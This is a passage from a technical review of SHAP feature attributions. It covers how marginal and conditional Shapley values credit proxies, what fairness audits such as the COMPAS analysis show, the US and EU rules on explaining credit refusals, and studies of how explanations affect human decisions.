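Adding a proxy to data with a known response function seems the most direct way to find out how high it would rank. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *φ-Table* with eight features. Two have linear effects, one has a symmetric curved effect and two interact. The other three are a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture of other features and pure noise. Kim and colleagues computed exact SHAP values for the known response in 100 replications, each with 2,500 observations.

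They then fitted a linear regression to the response, using only the features that SHAP ranked highest, and compared the SHAP ranking with the sizes of the coefficients. The average rank correlation was 0.464, and about 56% of the top SHAP features were not among the top features by coefficient size.

SHAP disagreed with the regression coefficients 56% of the time, but this isn't its error rate, because the coefficients aren't the correct ranking. For example, if the response is (x₁² − 1) + x₂ and the features are independent and standard normal, the average absolute SHAP score is 0.97 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂. The regression coefficient of x₁ is zero because x₁ and −x₁ have the same effect on the response. SHAP correctly ranks x₁ first, but the comparison would count this as a disagreement.

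Kim and colleagues say that proxies, redundant features and interacting features can all get high attributions without a clear direction, but they don't report the proxy's rank separately. The proxy's exact marginal values are zero if the response function doesn't use it, so it could rank high only if the function does use it or the scores are conditional.

Another of their experiments better shows how much the value function matters in practice. They trained neural networks on five real datasets and selected the top five features by marginal SHAP and by an approximation of conditional SHAP. The two lists shared an average of 52% of their features on air-quality data and 62% to 70% on the other four datasets, so they differed in about two of the five features on average. The conditional version had the lowest overlap, or tied for the lowest, on every dataset among the five alternatives they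 compared with marginal SHAP. The experiment doesn't show which list was correct, and some of the difference may come from estimation.

Occasionally a model's internal connections prove that it doesn't use a feature. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, studied small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each connection has one of a few possible weights, including zero. Some pixels have zero-weight connections to every neuron in the next layer, so changing them cannot affect the output. Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if the absolute value of its score exceeded a threshold, and checked how many of these pixels were unused.

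| SHAP sample size | Seconds to compute | Unused pixels among those marked relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 | 36.95% |

The error rate falls steadily as the sample grows, which suggests that sampling noise is the main cause of the errors. An image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ coalitions, so even a million samples cover almost none of them. Kar and colleagues instead attribute the errors to SHAP not using the network's internals, but exact marginal Shapley values would give an unused pixel a score of zero without using them.

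The percentages also depend on the threshold, since a higher one would exclude more of the small, noisy scores. The best baseline for them is the proportion of all pixels that are unused, which is the error rate we would expect from marking pixels at random. The study counts the pixels above a threshold but ignores their order, so we can't tell from it whether an unused pixel ever ranked first.

### What makes a watermark look important?

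In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions for images depend on what a model has learned or on what is visible in the picture. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, and placed a translucent watermark on some of the photographs. In one version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the answer. In another, half of each group had it, and in the last, none did.

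The networks learned to use the watermark when it was informative. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on test images where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training, and 0.79 on test images where it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on both sets of test images.

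Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. In images with the watermark, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance, regardless of which data the network was trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether it had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

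They conclude that attributions mostly follow salience, meaning visually prominent features such as brightness and sharp edges. A second experiment, with images of animals and vehicles, supports this. Networks trained on data where brightness was informative relied on it, since their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it was no longer informative. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, the importance assigned to the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

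Gradient SHAP's formula helps explain this, because it multiplies the model's sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between that pixel and a reference value. If the reference is black, coded as 0, and the sensitivity is the same, a pixel with a value of 0.9 gets three times the score of one with a value of 0.3. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values, the watermark lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP gave its area instead of raising it.

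However, a watermark that is uninformative about the animal may affect the network's output. It could be a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Suppose x₁ is the useful signal plus the watermark's brightness, and x₂ is that brightness alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, so x₂ has a weight equal in magnitude to that of x₁ despite being unrelated to the outcome. A high attribution for x₂ would then describe the model correctly.

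The benchmark in this study is therefore whether a feature carries information about the answer, which doesn't directly measure how much each network's output depends on the watermark. But the accuracy results show that the networks differed considerably in how they used the watermark, and a difference of 2% to 3% in the attributions is too small to help much in identifying the networks that relied on it.

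### Combinations that no one has measured

These experiments don't give a single error rate, because they use different correct answers and seldom vary the correlation.

| Study | Correct answer refers to | Feature correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cickovic and Serafino | Weights that generated the data | Absent, or 0.20 at the median |
| Krell and colleagues | Functions that generated the data, plus tests on the networks | Nine levels |
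| Kim and colleagues | Coefficients of a simplified model | Planted, not varied |
| Kar and colleagues | The network's own connections | Not varied |
| Clark and colleagues | Information about the answer | Watermark informative or not |

With plenty of noise-free data and every cause recorded, SHAP can recover the correct attributions almost perfectly even when features are strongly correlated. With a noisy outcome and 50 correlated features, rank agreement among the top ten can fall below 0.5. Some of that loss probably comes from training rather than from SHAP, but we don't know how much. Caraker and colleagues found that retraining reversed the order within three pairs of closely related measurements in the breast tumour data 28% to 42% of the time.

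None of the five studies in the table reports how often a proxy ranks first. The closest figure is Taufiq and colleagues' rate of just over 30% of individual cases, which applies only to exact conditional values and a linear model. These studies give no comparable figure for marginal, conditional or path-dependent scores checked against a tree ensemble or neural network trained on tabular data with correlated features.

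The bank simulation could supply many of these figures if researchers varied the noise and the correlation separately, compared each SHAP ranking with the fitted model as well as the generating weights, and recorded how often a feature with zero weight came first. Path-dependent TreeSHAP on boosted trees would be a good place to start, since none of the studies in the table tests it separately.

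## Should a feature that the model ignores ever get credit?

Exact marginal Shapley values always give an unused feature a score of zero, while conditional Shapley values give it credit for what it reveals about the features the model does use. Both calculations are correct, but researchers have argued since 2019 about which one measures a feature's importance. The answer matters most when the unused feature is a sensitive attribute such as race.

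### Setting an input or learning its value

Janzing and colleagues base their defence of marginal values on the point that a program's inputs cause its output. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set it by hand. Suppose a credit model uses age and income, and older applicants earn more. Among applicants who are 60, the average score reflects their higher incomes as well as their age. If we instead type 60 into the age field of every application and leave the incomes alone, only age has changed. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, "do" marks a value that someone has set:

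E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The remaining features keep their correlations with each other and lose only their link to the features we set. The formula holds regardless of what causes what in the outside world.

In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland tried to make SHAP more accurate by estimating the conditional distributions that its original definition called for. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop this line of work because they thought the definition was wrong and the software was right to use marginal distributions, which had been meant as a shortcut.

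Their experiments add little to this argument. In one, they repeatedly drew four features from a smartphone-motion dataset, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Marginal values came closer, but for a linear model that expression is the marginal Shapley value, so they could differ from it only through estimation error.

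### People who cannot exist

The objection to marginal values is that calculating them involves running the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census records, where filling in missing features can combine "never married" with "husband". The model has learned nothing about such people, so its output for them is poor evidence of how it treats real people. Aas, Jullum and Løland avoid most of these combinations by drawing the missing features from an estimated conditional distribution.

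Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Under marginal values, marital status ranked above relationship, the field that contains "husband". Under conditional values the two scored the same, because each nearly determines the other. Frye and colleagues prefer the conditional scores, but they also take the marginal scores to show that the network depends more directly on marital status. Both sides therefore accept the same facts about this network but disagree about which of them an explanation should report.

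Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how the model extrapolates. For example, if a third feature is the product of the first two, replacing it with almost any other value breaks that relationship. Conditional values require a model of how all the features relate, and they depend on which features the analyst lists.

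The second problem is that an unused feature's score depends on how many copies of the driver are listed. Suppose the output equals one standardised driver, such as a neighbourhood index, and an unused feature has a correlation of r with it. The unused feature then scores r/2 times its value. If we add an exact copy of the driver, the unused feature gets credit only when it comes before both, and its score falls to r/3 times its value. With nine identical columns, the multiplier is r/10. A lender could shrink the apparent influence of ethnicity by listing the same neighbourhood information several times. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about a sensitive feature and a non-sensitive duplicate of it, where two fairness audits of effectively the same model give different results. They don't take a side, and they advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where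 the scores have a clear meaning.

Readers may find the less realistic version easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature independently of all the others. This variant produces even more impossible inputs than ordinary marginal values do, and its clarity rating is not evidence that its scores are right.

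### Three experiments on the choice

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the data. They support this with three experiments on linear models.

Chen and colleagues used health-survey records of 25,535 people to model death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but they added it to the list of features to explain. Marginal values gave BMI no credit, while conditional values gave it some, which made the other features relatively less important. They calculated the conditional values assuming that the features were jointly normal.

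In the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking from the top, they replaced as many as ten features with their averages and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

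This outcome was certain in advance because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. Setting one feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal score, so going in order of marginal score lowers them at least as fast as any other order. The experiment does show that the difference can be large on real data. The earlier example of f = x₁, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, illustrates why. Conditional values rank the unused x₂ first, by 0.45 to 0.05, but setting x₂ to its average would not change that applicant's output, while setting x₁ to its average would lower it by 0.5.

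The third experiment favours conditional values. Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value, once with conditional values and once with marginal values. Both rankings found the 40 genes faster than a random order would, which finds about four of them in every hundred genes listed. The conditional ranking had found more of them than the marginal one at every position in the list.

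### Why the lasso matters

The advantage in the gene experiment comes from the lasso's arbitrary choice among correlated features. Suppose gene A is a cause, gene B is a bystander with a correlation of 0.9, and noise leads the lasso to keep the wrong one. If we give the gene it keeps a weight of 1 and assume normal features, the typical scores are:

| | Gene A (cause) | Gene B (bystander) |
| --- | --- | --- |
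| Lasso keeps B, marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Lasso keeps B, conditional | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Lasso keeps A, marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Lasso keeps A, conditional | 0.63 | 0.45 |

When the lasso keeps B, marginal values leave A, the true cause, tied with every other dropped gene, while conditional values rank it well above them. When the lasso keeps A, marginal values rank the genes correctly, and conditional values also give credit to B, which isn't a cause. Conditional values therefore help when the lasso often drops causes in favour of their correlated neighbours. If the model had the true 40 weights, marginal values would put all 40 causes first, and conditional values couldn't improve on that.

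Chen and colleagues' follow-up supports this explanation. When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, marginal values recovered more of the causes. The elastic net with marginal values did about as well as the lasso with conditional values. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

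### Indirect use of a protected attribute

Discrimination provides the best case for crediting a feature that the model ignores. US lenders once refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, which shut out Black residents without needing to record race. A model that uses postcodes can do the same. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives surnames and occupations as other examples of apparently neutral features that can carry the same information as a protected attribute (one, such as race or sex, that the law restricts using in decisions).

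A protected attribute's marginal value is zero for every model that leaves the attribute out, so it can't reveal this. Mase, Owen and Seiler made this objection in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), which proposed cohort Shapley, a form of conditional value in which v(S) is the average prediction among real people who match the person in question on every feature in S. Cohort Shapley requires the model's predictions but not access to the model.

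Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the US on their risk of reoffending. Race is not one of its inputs. They used records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida and coded each prediction as 1 for higher risk and 0 for lower. They then repeated the calculation with the actual outcome, whether police arrested the person again within two years. These are the average scores:

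| Feature | Prediction, Black | Prediction, White | Rearrest, Black | Rearrest, White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.032 | −0.048 |
| Prior offences | 0.016 | −0.024 | 0.012 | −0.018 |
| Age | 0.012 | −0.018 | 0.007 | −0.010 |
| Severity of charge | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| Sex | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Race raised the score of every Black defendant and lowered that of every White one. Each column adds up to the difference between that group's average and the overall average, so we can also read off the gap between the groups. COMPAS rated Black defendants higher-risk 24.6 percentage points more often, and cohort Shapley assigns 16.8 of those points to race, which COMPAS doesn't use. (This doesn't mean that race outranks prior offences for individuals. Prior offences push scores up for some people and down for others in the same group,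 and these effects largely cancel in the averages.)

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) describes a different audit, which alters the other features so that they no longer carry information about the protected attribute, then measures how much accuracy the model loses. This audit also detects indirect influence, but as *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out, it works only if the auditor can learn how the proxies relate to the other features.

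### What the credit cannot prove

A positive score for ethnic group is not evidence that a model redlines. Suppose one lender's model uses only a neighbourhood index and another's uses only missed payments, and each of these has a correlation of 0.4 with ethnic group. Ethnic group, which neither model uses, gets a score of 0.2 times its value in both cases. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) similarly points out that the existence of a possible proxy doesn't show that the model uses it, or that its use leads to worse treatment of the group. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* treats whether a model's use of a proxy amounts to discrimination as a normative judgement, and notes that business necessity may excuse it.

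This doubt applies to the COMPAS scores. The tool used information missing from the Florida records, and the study grouped ages into just three bands, so race could receive credit for age differences within a band. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) cites work by Rudin and colleagues that found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, and warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects. They also concede that crediting an unused feature would be bad advice for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

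Frye and colleagues tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. They simulated two sets of college admissions. In the first, men did better only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. The admission rates were almost the same, 62% for men and 38% for women in the first set and 64% and 36% in the second. (The printed equations for the first set give women the higher rate, so the department labels are presumably swapped.)

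Frye and colleagues trained a network on each dataset, with gender as an input, and ordinary Shapley values did not distinguish the fair process from the unfair one. They then counted only what gender added once the department was known. Gender's score vanished for the fair data and stayed positive for the unfair data. This works because they had decided that choice of department was a legitimate reason for the gap. For the two lenders, the same procedure would give the group feature a score of zero if we accepted the neighbourhood index as legitimate, so we have to make that decision ourselves.

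Auditors often don't have data on race and have to impute it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that imputing race can hide real disparities or create false ones. Conditional credit would be open to similar errors. If an auditor guesses race partly from postcode, a model that uses postcode will seem to depend on race more than it does.

### Are proxy audits a coin flip?

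Caraker and colleagues make a stronger claim, that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable under collinearity". Their theorem concerns two correlated features, such as postcode and income, one of which is a proxy for a protected attribute. The audit flags the proxy if it scores higher than the other feature, and according to the theorem this happens about half the time.

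The theorem requires the two features to have "similar" importance, but its proof relies on an earlier result for exactly interchangeable features. Similar is defined as an average difference in score of less than z times its standard deviation across retrained models. With the usual z of 1.96, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations would count as similar. If the differences are normally distributed, the same feature would rank first in 97% of models, and two audits would disagree about 6% of the time.

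Simulations by Caraker and colleagues also show that the problem can fade quickly as the difference between two features' effects grows. The researchers suggest that postcode and income have a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. At a correlation of 0.7, the order of two features reversed 53% of the time when their effects were equal, 19% when the effects differed by 0.1, and never when they differed by 0.2. At 0.9, as noted earlier, their two sets of runs conflict.

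The randomness comes from training, not from the audit. Two auditors who compute exact marginal scores for the same deployed model with the same reference data will get the same results, and these scores correctly describe how that model uses postcode. If the lender retrains the model, the new version needs its own audit.

The theorem also applies to the order of two scores, not to their size. Suppose a proxy and another feature, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.9. A model gives the proxy a weight of 0.6 and the other feature 0.4, and retraining swaps the weights. The proxy's typical marginal score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but its conditional score falls only from 0.55 to 0.51. An audit's result would reverse if it were based on whether the proxy ranks first, but would hardly change if it were based on how much conditional credit the proxy gets. *Explaining black box decisions by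 Shapley cohort refinement* describes this as an advantage of conditional credit when a penalty such as the lasso's makes a model use two similar features very unequally.

Conditional rankings of interchangeable features also reverse, but Caraker and colleagues tested this with the SHAP software's interventional mode, which computes marginal values, and they acknowledge that the test isn't definitive for conditional values. The theorem also doesn't cover an audit like the COMPAS one, which scores the protected attribute itself. The audit's scores depend only on the predictions, so retrained models that make nearly the same predictions will give race nearly the same credit.

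### Is "the model or the data" the right choice?

Recent work still uses Chen and colleagues' distinction between attributions that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates attributions from a model's predictions without access to the model itself, describes its results as true to the data "by necessity". But its attributions describe what the features reveal about the model's output, not about the outcome. All conditional Shapley values have this limitation, because their value function averages the model's output.

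A feature's link to the model's predictions can differ greatly from its link to the outcome. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the two features are independent with equal variance, and a poorly trained model outputs x₁ alone. Conditional values give x₂ a score of zero, although it accounts for half the variance in the outcome. In the gene experiment, a cause that the lasso dropped would likewise get no credit if it were independent of all the genes the lasso kept. In the COMPAS table, race gets an average score of 0.067 for Black defendants when cohort Shapley explains the predictions, but 0.032 when it explains the rearrests. Treating the first figure as a fact about rearrests would make the link look about twice as large as it is.

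To explain the data, we have to include the outcome in the value function. *Null importance* (2026) describes one way, in which v(S) measures how well a model restricted to the features in S predicts the outcome. The resulting Shapley values still don't show whether a feature is redundant. They average its contribution over all coalitions, so a feature that adds nothing once we know the others can still get a positive score.

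So the purpose settles the loan applicant's case, where an ignored feature should get no credit because changing it cannot help the applicant. It is less useful for redlining, which involves both a model that uses postcodes and a society in which postcodes track race. An auditor can examine these separately by measuring how far postcode moves the output and how postcodes and average outputs differ between racial groups. If race is the only feature known, v is the average output for that racial group, so comparing the averages reveals the disparity that conditional credit divides up. It is harder to judge whether the features behind the disparity are justified, and a score for race doesn't identify those features.

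## What happens when people act on a wrong ranking?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to be able to say why. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the stated reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. If the lender takes its reasons from the top of a SHAP ranking and the order is wrong, it can give the applicant a wrong reason.

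### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must relate only to factors scored in that system, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

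The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons but doesn't require either. Both choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

For a scorecard that simply adds up points, both methods give marginal Shapley values. The applicant's points on a factor, minus the average points, are the βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) of a linear model, and the two methods differ only in whose average they use. That choice can change the order, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 70:

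| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, at or just above the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 38 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 32 |

Compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 20 points for payment history and 15 for income. Compared with those who only just passed, the shortfalls are 8 and 12 points, so income comes first. Two lenders could use the same scorecard, follow the commentary and give the same applicant different main reasons. A random forest or neural network has no points per factor to compare, and it is less clear what would count as a substantially similar result.

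Conditional Shapley values are harder to reconcile with the commentary because they can assign a high value to a factor that the lender's system doesn't score. Averaging marginal Shapley values over several retrained models carries the same risk if the lender's model ignores one of the features. Marginal values computed for the deployed model alone avoid this problem. They can still change when the lender retrains the model. In the simulation, the top reason for 43% of refused applicants depended on which model was used. But each reason would be accurate for the model that made the decision.

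A ranking by marginal values can also omit a principal reason. Suppose debt lowers an applicant's score by 1 point relative to the average, but the model has five nearly identical debt columns, each of which lowers the score by 0.2. Four other factors lower the score by 0.3 each. A list of the top four columns leaves out debt, which accounts for 45% of the shortfall. The commentary doesn't discuss correlated factors, but adding up the five debt values before ranking would put debt first in this case.

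Automatic refusals can cause a similar problem. If a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy as the reason. But a SHAP ranking of the whole system might not put the bankruptcy first, just as the feature that determined the output scored 0 in the two-feature tree discussed earlier.

### Which US guidance is still in force?

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of sample notices, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation and its commentary still apply, so lenders that use complex models must still give accurate reasons.

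Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments removed the "effects test" (disparate impact), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added conditions for special-purpose credit programmes. These changes matter more for the audits of indirect discrimination discussed in the previous section than for refusal notices.

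Bank supervisors have also replaced SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance behind the system Pandey describes. According to Pandey, that system's audit documents recorded a false reason. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess some models' design. It doesn't name SHAP or require any explanation method. It applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

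One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank departs from good practice if it records a false reason in an internal file, but it may break Regulation B if it sends a false reason to a refused applicant.

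### Explaining an automated decision in the EU

In Europe, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A customer asked for an explanation under this law after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case.

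The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step is enough. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

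The Court did not prescribe an attribution method. But a list that includes an unused feature would misstate which data the company used, so conditional values would again be a poor choice. Marginal values avoid this error, but they are less suited to the Court's suggestion that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

For example, suppose a lender calculates risk as 0.6 × debt + 0.3 × missed payments + 0.1 × postcode risk. Each feature runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.55. An applicant has average debt (0.5) and 0.9 on the other two features, so their risk is 0.66. The marginal SHAP scores are 0.12 for missed payments, 0.04 for postcode risk and 0 for debt, which ranks last because this applicant's debt is average. Reducing debt to 0.3 would lower the risk to 0.54 and get the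 applicant accepted, while reducing postcode risk to 0 would only lower it to 0.57. The SHAP scores are correct, but an applicant who took the ranking as advice would try to move house before paying off debt.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by the decisions of certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' credit as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Neither article requires SHAP, a feature ranking or a particular value function.

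The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, so Article 13 may not apply from the original date. The proposal did not directly postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

### How explanations change people's decisions

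Explanations may also influence the staff who make the final decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, one of real card transactions and four covering credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could look up the feature values. In most conditions, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores and short reasons generated from those scores. The study compared explanations based on eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation at all.

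None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Several raised confidence, though by different amounts:

| Explanation | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Search for counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Average values as baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |

(These are relative odds, after adjusting for factors such as the difficulty of the case. The counterfactual version fills in missing features with values that would change the prediction.)

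The increase for marginal values could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that every SHAP explanation makes people overconfident. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44, so they could have moderately helped or harmed accuracy. Even so, participants shown conditional values became more confident but showed no sign of becoming more accurate. The model's errors affected accuracy much more than any explanation did.

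Conditional values can give credit to features the model doesn't use. They also raised confidence the most in the study, but we can't infer that one caused the other. The study didn't establish which of the features it displayed were proxies, or whether any proxy ranked above a feature that drove the model's decisions.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with a public employment service in the EU. Counsellors there rate each newly unemployed person's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. An XGBoost model gave them a rating, which they could keep or change. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw six features chosen by SHAP, while 77 at three other centres saw only the model's output.

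Counsellors tended to lower the model's risk ratings for people with a college education, although the model associated college education with higher risk. Wan and colleagues looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk and later checked who had stayed unemployed. The counsellors who saw SHAP were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the others when college education was not among the six features, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the additional loss in accuracy came from cases where they changed the model's rating.

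With only six centres, some of this difference could come from the centres themselves, and the published regressions don't adjust for individual centres. But a general difference in skill wouldn't explain why the gap was much larger when college education appeared. Wan and colleagues argue that seeing the feature drew counsellors' attention to their disagreement with the model and away from other information.

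The harm doesn't show that SHAP ranked college education wrongly, because a correct ranking might have caused it too. The experiment didn't test whether college education drove the model's decisions or was a proxy for something like occupation.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, examined what happened when the explanation agreed with the counsellors. Seeing SHAP raised their confidence more when at least four of the six features were ones that strongly influenced their own assessments. The increase was 0.28 points larger, on a five-point scale, than in cases with no such features. That difference fell to 0.08 when the comparison group also included cases with one such feature, and to 0.03 when it included cases with two, so the effect was small in most comparisons. A familiar proxy at the top of a ranking might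 reassure people in the same way, but this is a guess.

Neither study isolates the effect of ranking a proxy too high. To measure it, researchers could give two groups the same cases and model output, show one group a correct ranking and the other a ranking with a proxy moved to the top, and compare the groups' decisions.

### Rankings reported as findings

In research, a wrong ranking can influence people who never see the model. Wang and colleagues criticised business papers for reading SHAP or LIME scores as facts about the data. Those papers mostly drew conclusions about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, which of two features matters more, and which features matter most. One paper advised hotel managers to plan their services around the features SHAP identified. Another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

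Acting on a SHAP ranking can waste money even if SHAP describes the model correctly. In the simulated subscription business discussed earlier, a manager who followed SHAP's ranking and spent more on advertising would gain no renewals.

Wang and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features. They checked whether the explanations gave each feature's effect the right sign, put the features in the right order and identified the most important ones. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent, the data included every relevant feature and the model predicted well. Correlation between features made the match worse.

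For SHAP, much of the mismatch comes from comparing a feature's effect with its score, which also depends on how far the person's value is from the average. Suppose each extra year of schooling raises income by 2 units, and someone has three years less schooling than average. The marginal score for schooling is 2 × (−3) = −6. A researcher who reads the minus sign as the effect of schooling would wrongly conclude that education lowers income.

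Wang and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average. Here that gives −6/−3 = 2, the correct effect. They also found that averaging explanations over several accurate models helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of these fixes removed the problem completely, and division can't correct a misleading weight. In the earlier example, where feature D is correlated with an unrecorded cause, dividing D's scores would return the model's weight of −0.6, although D's real effect is +0.1.

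## Can knowledge of cause and effect correct the ranking?

Several researchers have used causal graphs to build knowledge of cause and effect into the Shapley calculation. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Their methods change different parts of the calculation, and some no longer explain the model.

Suppose smoking (x₁) causes lung damage and stained fingers (x₂), but the stains do no harm. Both features are standardised and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each unit of smoking adds one unit of damage. A model predicts damage as f = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, perhaps because it learned from unreliable smoking records. The marginal Shapley values have standard deviations of 0.40 for smoking and 0.60 for stained fingers, so the proxy ranks first. With conditional Shapley values, the standard deviations are closer,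 at 0.52 and 0.59, but the order is the same.

### Letting causes enter first

Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the feature orderings in which known causes come before their effects. These values still use the conditional value function.

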